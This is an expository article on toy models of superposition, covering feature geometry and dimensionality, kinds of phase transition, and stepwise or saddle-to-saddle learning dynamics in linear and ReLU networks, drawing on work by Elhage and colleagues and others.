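# How Features Form in Toy Models of Superposition

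## The toy model and what can be measured while it trains

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks trained on artificial data to study how a network fits many pieces of information into few dimensions. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *feature* is a property of the input that the layer may represent, such as a curve at a certain spot in an image or a mention of a famous person in a text. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain networks from their internal workings, because overlapping features are hard to tell apart and list.

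*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard example. It showed superposition in a network simple enough to inspect completely. The researchers created the data themselves, so they knew every feature the network could learn. The list of features, together with the direction the network gives each one, is the *ground truth* for checking measurements. With it, an experimenter can also see at any training step which features the network has learned, how much room each one has, and which others interfere with it.

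### Features as directions

Researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature by a direction. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and value xᵢ on some input, the layer's activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over the features present. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language models, gave an early example. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

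A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. With m features or fewer, each can have a direction perpendicular to the rest, and reading the activation along that direction returns only that feature's value. With more than m features, some directions must overlap, so reading along one of them also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. This error is called *interference*. The overlaps can be small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Sparsity* reduces interference more, because most features are absent from most inputs (few words in a body of text refer to Martin Luther King), so overlapping features are seldom active together.

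Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes them with an example. If two perpendicular feature directions lie along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Superposition therefore has to be identified from the angles between feature directions rather than from neuron responses alone.

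### The model and its data

The toy model squeezes n features through m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to get them back. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A matrix W with m rows and n columns produces the hidden activation h = Wx, so column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The transpose of the same matrix maps h back to n numbers. The network then adds a list of n biases, b, and applies a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

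x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Reusing W for the return trip, instead of training a second matrix, removes any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature.

Elhage and colleagues wanted data with three properties they expected of the real world: features are sparse, they outnumber the available dimensions, and some matter more than others. They set each xᵢ to zero with probability S and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, and 1−S is the probability that the feature is active. To make some features matter more, they weighted the squared error by an importance Iᵢ:

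L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

In one experiment with n = 20 and m = 5, each feature's importance was 0.7 times that of the previous feature.

If the network does not represent a feature, its best constant output for that feature is the average, (1−S)/2, which it can produce exactly with a positive bias. The expected squared error is then (1−S)/3 − (1−S)²/4. At S = 0.9, the output is 0.05 and the error is about 0.031. Superposition lowers the total loss when the interference it adds increases the error by less than this.

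A network with two hidden dimensions and five features of unequal importance represents more of the features as they become sparser. With dense data, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, the four most important features form two *antipodal pairs*, each made of two features pointing in opposite directions along the same line, and only the least important feature is dropped. At 90 percent sparsity, the network represents all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

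### Why a ReLU and a negative bias make overlap affordable

Before the ReLU acts, output i equals

|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The leading term is the signal and the sum is the interference. In a network without the ReLU, the loss has roughly the form Σᵢ Iᵢ(1−|Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². Increasing |Wᵢ| towards 1 shrinks the first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call feature benefit. Every overlap, positive or negative, adds to the second sum. Under this loss, representing more than m features never helps.

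The ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps on inputs with a single active feature. If only feature j is active and Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, output i is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, the correct value. When features are very sparse, most nonzero inputs have a single active feature, because the probability that a particular set of k features is active and all others are silent is (1−S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, which falls quickly with k as S approaches 1.

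Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features are stored in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the two are stored in the directions +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ unless both features are active. In that case h is zero and both features read as absent, which happens with probability p² and gives a total expected error of 2p². Storing one feature and reporting the other as zero gives an expected error of p, so sharing the dimension is better when p is below 1/2. Reporting the ignored feature's average instead reduces that error to p(1−p), which lowers the break-even point to p = 1/3. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance however sparse the features are, while the share explained by the ReLU readout approaches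 100 percent as they become sparser.

Three features in a plane behave similarly. When their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has overlap −1/2. A single active feature with value t produces (t, −t/2, −t/2) before the ReLU and (t, 0, 0) after it, so the input is recovered exactly. If all three are active with equal values, their directions cancel and h is zero, so no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

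With five directions in a plane, neighbours are only 72 degrees apart and their overlap is positive, so the ReLU no longer removes the interference between them without a negative bias. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the pentagon at which the loss is stationary when exactly one feature is active per input. Each direction has length 1.170 and each bias is −0.282. The overlap between neighbours is then 1.370 × 0.309 = 0.423, so a feature with value x drives its neighbour's output to 0.423x − 0.282 before the ReLU. The ReLU sets this to zero for every x below two thirds, and even at x = 1 only 0.14 leaks through. The bias also lowers a feature's own output to 1.370x − 0.282, so values below about 0.21 are lost, and the extra length of the directions makes up for the bias only at higher values.

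### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Length shows whether the network represents a feature. It does not show whether the feature has its direction to itself. For that, Elhage and colleagues defined the *feature dimensionality*

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up how strongly all the features, i among them, show up along its direction. For directions of length 1 the arithmetic fits in a few lines:

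| Arrangement | Dimensions used | Overlaps with the other features | Denominator | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of its own | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Antipodal pair | 1 | one of −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 2 | two of −1/2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | three of −1/3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 2 | two of 0.309, two of −0.809 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

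Stretching all the directions by the same factor multiplies the numerator and denominator of D by the same amount, so the pentagon with lengths of 1.170 also has D = 2/5.

A feature that the network has not learned has D = 0. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0 for a vector of length zero, but the limit is 0. For example, a stray vector of length 0.01 in the plane of the triangle has D = 0.0001/1.5001, or about 0.00007.

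In each row of the table, D times the number of features equals the number of dimensions they use. For example, five features at 2/5 fill two dimensions. As Shi and colleagues point out, D is the same quantity that Scherlis and colleagues, also in 2022, called feature capacity, and in general its sum over all features is at most m. D can therefore be read as each feature's share of a fixed budget. But D depends only on W, not on the bias, the data or the reconstruction error, so a high D does not guarantee an accurate reading of the feature.

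### What fully trained networks look like

The clearest evidence on geometry comes from what Elhage and colleagues call uniform superposition, where all features are independent, equally important and equally sparse. They trained networks with n = 400 and m = 30 at a range of sparsities, and summarized each network by m divided by the sum of the squared lengths |Wᵢ|². A learned feature has a length near 1 and an ignored one a length near 0, so the sum is roughly the number of learned features, and the ratio is roughly the number of dimensions per learned feature.

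As the data become sparser, the ratio of dimensions to features falls unevenly. It stays at 1, and then at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities. At 1/2, the features form antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions hold about 60 features.

Plotting D for each feature shows more of these sticking points, with values clustering at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. Most of these fractions appear in the table above. The 3/8 comes from the square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees, whose eight corners share three dimensions. Individual features don't cluster at 1, even though the average D is 1 for dense data. When nearly all features are active at once, nothing in the data favours one feature's direction over a mixture of several, so the network fills its 30 dimensions with arbitrary mixtures.

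A 30-dimensional arrangement consists of small pieces in mutually perpendicular subspaces. For example, five points in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. Each feature has 3/5 of a dimension on average, but no cluster appears at 3/5. The three triangle features have 2/3 each and the two poles, an antipodal pair, have 1/2 each, which adds up to three dimensions. Features in separate pieces do not interfere with each other. This may be why training favours such arrangements, since interference from several features at once raises the loss especially sharply.

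Several outside groups have reproduced parts of this geometry. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI, for example, reported similar plots of feature dimensionality "with very little fuss". The exact values of n and m matter little as long as n is much larger than m; doubling m doubles the number of features learned. But Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and expected it to be partly peculiar to the toy model. This expectation has some support, because the geometry can change with the loss function. Shi and colleagues report that the quadratic objective of Scherlis and colleagues favours one large shared block in cases where the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Training can also stop short of the best arrangement, so with two hidden dimensions Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

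### What an experimenter can record, and why a language model is different

All the geometric quantities above depend only on the network's weights and biases, so an experimenter can compute them at any training step. Rotating all the hidden directions together changes the entries of W but not the output, so single entries of W are not meaningful. The same rotation leaves WᵀW unchanged. This n by n matrix has the squared lengths |Wᵢ|² on its diagonal and the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ off it, which determine the lengths, angles and D. The experimenter can also track the biases and the loss. Because the data are synthetic, it is possible to draw unlimited new samples and measure the loss for each feature separately.

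It is useful to track D as well as length. If a feature has length 1 and a dimension to itself, and another feature then grows in the opposite direction, the first feature's length stays at 1 while its D falls from 1 to 1/2. Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's D beside the loss curve over training, which is how they noticed features jumping between the fractions.

Researchers can't make the same plots directly for a language model, because they have no list of features to start from and no matrix with one labelled column per feature. They must estimate both the features and their directions from the model's activations. They commonly use a *sparse autoencoder*, a wide, sparsely active network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. A crosscoder does the same for several models or checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at once.

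Good test scores don't guarantee that these estimates are right. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. They also stress that the researcher chooses the autoencoder's width, so the number of learned directions is not a count of the model's features. D is especially sensitive to such errors because its denominator sums over every feature. If a feature has its own dimension but the autoencoder splits it into two identical directions, each copy gets D = 1/2, the same value as a feature in an antipodal pair. Some properties may not correspond to single directions at all. In certain language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A language model's training loss measures how well the model predicts the next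 piece of text, which gives no separate error for each feature.

### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a material as some condition varies, such as water freezing as the temperature drops. Writers on toy models use the phrase for several different things, depending on whether the width of the network, the number of samples, or the training step is varying.

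A *width transition* is a change that appears across separate, fully trained networks as their width m grows. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied one in *Emergent phases of superposition*, using n = 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. In narrow networks the features fall into two groups, one with sizeable directions and one with almost none, even though all features are distributed alike in the data. Wider networks represent more features, until the second group disappears at a critical width. That width grows roughly as n(1−S) · log(1/(1−S)), where n(1−S) is the average number of active features. The loss falls slowly with m below the critical width and approximately as 1/m above it.

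The fraction of features represented reaches 1 continuously, and Guo and colleagues note that the transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of very large systems. The 2022 paper uses "phase change" more loosely, for any discontinuous change, and mostly in connection with the data. With two features and one hidden dimension, for example, the best arrangement switches abruptly at certain values of sparsity and importance, because the loss curves of two arrangements cross. The paper's phase diagrams also compare fully trained networks.

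A *Bayesian transition* involves no training run. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given N training samples, and asks where most of that probability lies. In the account of Chen and colleagues, the answer depends on which region of weights has the lowest value of approximately

N·L + λ·log N

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity based on how fast the volume of nearby, equally good weights shrinks. Because N grows faster than log N, more samples shift the balance towards solutions with low loss, even complex ones. With n = 6 and m = 2, the theory put the switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at about N = 600. Sampling from the actual distribution showed it between 600 and 700.

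A *training transition* happens in one network as it trains on a fixed dataset. The loss plateaus while the weights stay near one arrangement, then drops quickly as they move to another. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition and say it need not be related to the Bayesian kind. For example, the switch between the pentagon and the hexagon shows up clearly as N grows, but they never saw it during training. Posterior probability can shift from one region to another without passing through the weights in between, but gradient descent has to get there step by step, and the regions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

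The width transition doesn't show when features form either. Guo and colleagues examined networks after 30,000 steps, and the surviving features could have formed together or one after another and produced the same final weights.

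## Why linear networks learn features one at a time

In a *linear network*, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, with no ReLU, so superposition never helps. When training starts from small weights, a linear network still learns the structure in its data one piece at a time, often with a flat stretch of loss before each piece. Researchers can solve this training exactly, so they can work out how much of the stepwise learning comes from multiplying weight matrices together rather than from superposition.

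### The toy model without its ReLU

Removing the ReLU from the toy model leaves x' = WᵀWx + b. The bias accounts for the inputs' averages, and WᵀW has to reproduce their variation around those averages using only m directions. *Principal component analysis*, a standard statistical method, solves the same problem. It finds the directions along which the data vary most, called principal components, and keeps the top m.

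The loss has a simple landscape, which Chen and colleagues trace to work by Baldi and Hornik in 1989. It has one minimum, up to rotations of the hidden space, where the network has captured the m strongest components. Every other point with zero slope is a *saddle point*, from which at least one direction leads downhill. The saddles occur at a series of decreasing losses. At one of them, the network has captured three components but not the fourth. Growing the fourth would lower the loss, but if its strength is exactly zero, the gradient that would make it grow is also zero.

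If the toy model's features are independent and differ in importance or frequency, the components are the features. When the learned columns of W are perpendicular, the interference terms vanish, and under gradient descent |Wᵢ|² grows in proportion to Iᵢvᵢ|Wᵢ|²(1 − |Wᵢ|²), where vᵢ is the feature's variance. A feature grows slowly while its column is small, and faster if Iᵢvᵢ is larger. For sparse features vᵢ is roughly (1−S)/3, so doubling a feature's activation probability about doubles its growth rate. When all features are equally important and equally sparse, this linear theory doesn't predict an order, so experiments are needed to determine whether large toy models learn features in sequence or in parallel.

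### Solving a network with two weight matrices

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the more general case y = W₂W₁x, where a linear network learns to map inputs to target outputs under squared error. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the network can learn only from the correlations between inputs and outputs. A *singular value decomposition* splits the table of these correlations into *modes*. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two vary together.

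For one mode, let a be the strength of the weights from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength of the weights from there to its output pattern. The network's version of the mode has strength ab, and the loss is lowest when ab = s. If each mode starts with a hidden direction to itself, the modes do not affect each other, and gradient descent with small steps follows

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

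where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The update to each layer is the remaining error multiplied by the strength of the *other* layer. When both strengths are tiny, both updates are tiny, however large the error is.

The quantity a² − b² stays constant during training, so weights that start small keep a and b almost equal. Writing u for ab, the product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and with a = b this becomes

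τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing towards a limit. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

The strength first grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s, tracing an S-shaped curve. It reaches s/2 when the term with the exponential equals 1, which happens at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

A mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

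Take a strong mode with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, both starting at u₀ = 0.001. The strong mode reaches half its final value at (τ/6) ln 2999, or about 1.33τ, and the weak one at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. With the loss defined as half the summed squared errors, the run looks like this:

| Time | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
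| 0.5τ | 0.02 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5τ | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5τ | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The loss hardly moves at first, falls by about 4.5 when the strong mode arrives, and loses the last 0.5 with the weak mode.

In a network with a single weight matrix, modes that start near zero follow u = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Every mode reaches half its final value at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength, and there is no plateau. The staircase requires a product of weights, which the toy model has because it uses W twice. Adding more matrices lengthens the plateau. With three, u initially grows at a rate proportional to u^(4/3), and the time to leave the neighbourhood of zero scales as u₀^(−1/3) rather than logarithmically. For s = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, that time is about 100τ, compared with 6.9τ for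 two matrices.

### When the steps are visible

The middle step is hard to see in the example above. A network that has learned only the strong mode has a loss of 0.5, but the loss stays within 5 percent of that value for just 0.14τ because the weak mode is already growing. Starting from u₀ = 10⁻⁶ moves the halfway times to 2.49τ and 6.91τ and lengthens the pause near 0.5 to about 2.2τ.

A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its final strength, however small the starting weights are, but the wait before the climb grows with ln(1/u₀). On a plot of the full run, the climbs therefore look steeper as u₀ shrinks.

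The gap between the strengths matters even more. With strengths of 3 and 1, the two climbs don't overlap if u₀ is below about 0.007. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, u₀ would have to be around 10⁻²⁰ to keep them separate, so from any ordinary starting point the loss would fall in a single smooth drop.

The derivation assumed that each mode had its own hidden direction from the start, but real training begins with random weights. Saxe and colleagues ran simulations with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output properties to see whether this difference mattered. Linear networks starting from small random weights followed the formula fairly well, and so did a network with a tanh nonlinearity, though they cautioned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

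*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) explains why random starts work. It studies training with one weight matrix started at zero and the other at small random values, again with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Training splits into two phases. First, the directions of the network's modes turn towards those of the data while the loss stays at its starting value, so a flat loss curve can hide a lot of change in the weights. Then the strengths rise, largest first, with a mode of strength s emerging after a time of about ln(1/ρ)/2s, where ρ sets the starting scale. This agrees with the 2013 formula.

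Martin and colleagues found that the staircase in the loss curve disappears when the number of modes grows along with the network. The drops become so numerous and closely spaced that the loss falls smoothly, even though the network still learns the strongest modes first. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against one-at-a-time learning.

### From saddle to saddle

The flat stretches in the loss curve correspond to saddle points. A network with small initial weights starts near the saddle at the origin, where every mode has strength zero. The strongest mode grows until the network comes near the saddle where only that mode is present. The loss then stalls until the next mode has grown enough to reduce it noticeably. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. Each saddle on the path corresponds to a linear map of higher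 *rank* than the one before, where rank is the number of independent directions the map uses.

Whether a network starts near a saddle depends on the size of its initial weights. If their variance shrinks as width^(−γ), very wide networks start close to a saddle and far from any global minimum when γ is above 1, but close to a global minimum and far from any saddle when γ is below 1. Jacot and colleagues proved their account only for the path between the first two saddles and supported the rest with numerical experiments.

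These results describe gradient descent on the full dataset, while practical training computes each step from a small random batch. The resulting noise could in principle push a network away from a saddle early. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise does not change the overall pattern. If the layers start aligned and balanced, the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Their experiments showed qualitatively the same behaviour without this assumption.

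Adding the ReLU back changes the saddles. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues saw plateaus where the features were arranged in polygons, which we wouldn't expect a linear network to form.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children usually learn to tell animals from plants before they learn to tell birds from fish. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the linear theory to explain why a network would do the same. They modelled properties as spreading down an evolutionary tree with occasional mutations, and showed that broader branches give modes with larger singular values, which the network learns sooner.

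Their illustration uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. To make the arithmetic easy, suppose that all four share one property, the animals share another, the plants a third, and each has one of its own. The modes then have these strengths:

- what all four have in common: √7, or about 2.65
- animals against plants: √3, or about 1.73
- canary against salmon, and oak against rose: 1 each

From u₀ = 0.001, their halfway times are 1.49τ, 2.15τ and 3.45τ. The network learns the general facts first and the two fine distinctions last, at the same time.

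A network's prediction about a single property can get worse during training. For example, the correct value for whether a salmon can fly is 0. The mode common to all four items adds 1/4 to the prediction, because one of the four flies, and the animal-plant mode adds another 1/4, because one of the two animals flies. The prediction therefore climbs towards 1/2 before the canary-salmon mode subtracts 1/2 and returns it to 0. Saxe and colleagues call these temporary errors illusory correlations and compare them to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a network with one weight matrix never produces these errors.

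The modes a linear network learns are patterns shared by many items and properties, so they match individual features only when the features vary independently. Here the network learns "can fly" in parts, one with each of three modes.

### The first saddle in deep ReLU networks

According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), several groups have reported stepwise loss curves in nonlinear networks, including image models such as residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers one framework for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks, in which networks first learn solutions that need few hidden units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads), then ones that need more.

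The most detailed results for deep ReLU networks describe how the weights leave the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, separated the weights into an overall size and a direction. Near the origin, the direction changes much faster than the size and settles on an *escape direction*. The weights then grow along it, and the loss suddenly drops. In the fastest escape direction, deep layers are close to rank one. Their largest singular value is guaranteed to exceed the others by a factor that grows as the fourth root of the layer's position, so the factor doubles when the position increases sixteenfold.

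Early layers can have rank higher than one. With eight points on a circle and alternating targets, the best rank-one escape in a network with three weight matrices has speed 0.414, while an escape with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Wider networks found the faster escape more often.

Bantzis and colleagues also trained a six-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The loss curve showed two saddles. After the first escape, one singular value dominated every layer, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second large one appeared towards the end of training. This fits the idea that rank increases from saddle to saddle, but their proofs cover only the first escape. A four-layer network showed less distinct plateaus, which suggests that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights to produce clear ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes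 the later saddles of deep networks as an open problem, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that in larger settings the clean sequence mixes with noisy, high-dimensional effects.

### Learning one skill after another

A network can also learn tasks in sequence because they interfere during optimization or build on each other. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed both effects with *sparse parity* tasks, in which a network receives 32 bits and must predict whether the number of 1s among a few particular bits is odd, without being told which bits matter.

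In one experiment, a small network was trained on two such tasks at once, one using bits 1 and 2 and the other bits 3 and 4. The second task had a tenth of the weight of the first. The network made rapid progress on the second task only after it had finished learning the first. In total, the second task took about twice as long as the first, not the ten times as long that its weaker gradient would suggest.

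The optimizer explains the difference. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. In a simplified model with two independent tasks, this made the delay grow roughly as one over the rare task's frequency. SignGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. The common task's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs, so the rare task makes little progress until the common one is almost done. The two tasks take about the same time, which gives the factor of two. Adam, the optimizer in the parity experiment, falls between gradient descent and SignGD.

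In the linear theory, weak modes are delayed because they grow slowly on their own, so removing the strong ones would not speed them up. Under SignGD, by contrast, removing the common task would let the rare one start at once. With many tasks in the simplified model, the strict sequence appeared clearly only when frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few tasks. Later tasks had smoother curves.

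To test whether learning one task depends on learning others, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally weighted tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the four-bit task right after it had mastered both smaller ones. But four-bit parity is harder and has weaker gradients at first, so it might have come last anyway. To check, they replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but shares no bits with the other two. The network learned this task much later, so in the first experiment it must have been using the two smaller answers to compute the larger one.

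## Jumps and changes of shape observed in 2022

In a linear network, the loss falls in steps because weak patterns take a long time to grow out of small weights. Putting the ReLU back lets features overlap, so a new feature can also push the existing ones into a different arrangement. Elhage and colleagues saw this happen in their 2022 toy models. Their paper is mainly about fully trained networks, but it has a short section on training, which they called "a brief detour", that describes two experiments. Among other things, they wanted to know whether networks use superposition from early on or only once they run out of room.

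### Equal features that jump between levels

The first experiment used many features of equal importance and sparsity. Elhage and colleagues picked one network whose features had all ended up in antipodal pairs, so each feature finished with a dimensionality D of 1/2. They plotted each feature's D during training alongside the loss curve.

Some features jumped from one value of D to another instead of drifting smoothly towards 1/2, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls these "energy level" jumps, a term from physics, where an electron in an atom can have only certain energies.

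Because the features are equal, the loss depends on their arrangement and not on which feature is in which position. Swapping two features would not change the loss, so any lasting drop must come from a better arrangement, such as one that makes room for another feature. Nothing in the data distinguishes one feature from another, so the random starting weights and random training samples must determine which features jump.

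The drop in loss from a single jump can be estimated. Suppose that S = 0.9 and that one hidden dimension holds a single feature. The network ignores a second feature, which adds 0.031 to the loss. If the second feature then takes the opposite direction along the same line, the pair makes errors only when both features are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The expected error is (1−S)²/3, or about 0.003, so the loss falls by about 0.028.

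The same pair could be one of many in a network with n = 400 and m = 30, the size Elhage and colleagues used to study geometry. If the network ends up with 30 antipodal pairs, it ignores 340 features, which together contribute about 10.5 to the loss. Representing one more feature lowers that total by about a quarter of a percent. An experimenter would easily miss this change on a loss curve, but on a plot of D, one line jumps from 0 to 1/2 while another falls from 1 to 1/2.

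### Six features in three dimensions

The second experiment had n = 6 and m = 3, so the researchers could draw the six feature directions as points in three-dimensional space. They divided the features into two independent sets of three. The features in a set were always active together, though their values were independent. Elhage and colleagues compare such sets to properties an image classifier might use. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures of animals, and corners, windows and doors in pictures of buildings.

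The loss fell in distinct stages, and each stage matched a simple geometric change in the six directions. The network first learned the linear solution that principal component analysis would give, then moved to a better, nonlinear one. The six directions ended up pointing to the corners of an octahedron, which form three opposite pairs along three perpendicular lines.

The statistics of the data explain why a linear stage would come first. Each set is active with probability p = 1−S. Within a set, the component common to all three features has variance 5p/6 − 3p²/4, while each of the two components that describe how the features differ has variance p/12. When p is small, the common component has about ten times the variance of each of the others, and in a linear network it would grow about ten times faster. Such a network would therefore learn whether each set is active well before it could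 tell the features within a set apart.

The table gives the expected loss of several arrangements when all features are equally important. The linear rows leave out the ReLU, and the octahedra have unit-length directions and zero biases.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | At S = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned, constant outputs | 2p − 3p²/2 | 0.185 |
| Linear, one component per set | p/3 | 0.033 |
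| Linear, the best three components | p/4 | 0.025 |
| Octahedron, two of the three pairs inside a set | 2p/3 + p²/3 | 0.070 |
| Octahedron, every pair across the sets | p² | 0.010 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two common components. After representing these, a linear network has one hidden dimension left for four equally weak components, so it gains little more. The octahedron does better than any linear solution when p is below 1/4, provided that it pairs the right features.

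In the final octahedron, each antipodal pair joins features from different sets, so the three features of a set lie along perpendicular lines and don't interfere. If only one set is active, the network recovers all three values exactly, because the ReLU zeroes the three opposite outputs. Errors arise only when both sets are active, which happens with probability p². An octahedron with an antipodal pair inside a set makes errors every time that set is active. At S = 0.9 its loss is seven times that of the final octahedron, but D is 1/2 for every feature in both, so tracking D alone would not reveal the difference.

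To get from the linear solution to the octahedron, the network has to separate features that it first treated alike. Elhage and colleagues saw the feature directions split apart and compared this to earlier work on hierarchically organized features. In that work, both deep linear and nonlinear networks split their representations in a similar way, and the analysis tracked the order of the splits, as in the example of the canary and the salmon. The toy model also shows the geometric shape that the directions form after they split.

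An existing theorem showed that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation to their task early in training. The toy data don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, but Elhage and colleagues thought the same mechanism probably caused the linear start. This also fits the later theory by Zhang and colleagues, in which many kinds of network learn simpler solutions first.

The octahedron was a strong attractor, but networks took different routes to it, diverging at a stage labelled C. Some went directly into an antiprism, while others organized their features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presumed that the route depended on which arrangement the network was closest to when the previous stage ended.

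A six-point antiprism consists of two parallel triangles, one twisted by 60 degrees relative to the other. Suppose each triangle holds one correlated set and every direction has length 1. Let h be the height of each triangle above or below the centre, and r the radius of the triangle, so that r² + h² = 1. Two features in the same set then have overlap h² − r²/2. This overlap is zero when h² = 1/3, and at that height the antiprism is a regular octahedron.

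In a taller antiprism, features in the same set are too close together and interfere whenever the set is active. Spreading the triangles out steadily lowers this interference, which reaches zero at the octahedron. A network in such an antiprism can therefore change into an octahedron without its loss rising. A network with paired features within a set cannot do this as easily because it has to break up those pairs first.

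### Are smooth loss curves made of small jumps?

Based on the first experiment, Elhage and colleagues conjectured that the seemingly smooth fall of the loss in larger models is made up of many small jumps, as features move between configurations. The arithmetic above shows how this could work. If each jump lowers the loss by a fraction of a percent and hundreds of features jump at different times, the steps would be too small and too close together to see.

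Elhage and colleagues could point to other sudden changes inside networks. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had reported that induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it earlier in the text, form abruptly in language models. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had found sudden changes in networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Elhage and colleagues also mentioned grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts, much later and often abruptly, to get new examples right. But all of these changes are large enough to notice, so they don't show that smooth stretches of a loss curve contain smaller ones.

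Wu and Mossing, the OpenAI researchers who reproduced the geometry, also reproduced the plot of jumping features. Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made plots from very small toy models that fitted the same picture of training. So the jumps probably didn't come from a bug in the original code.

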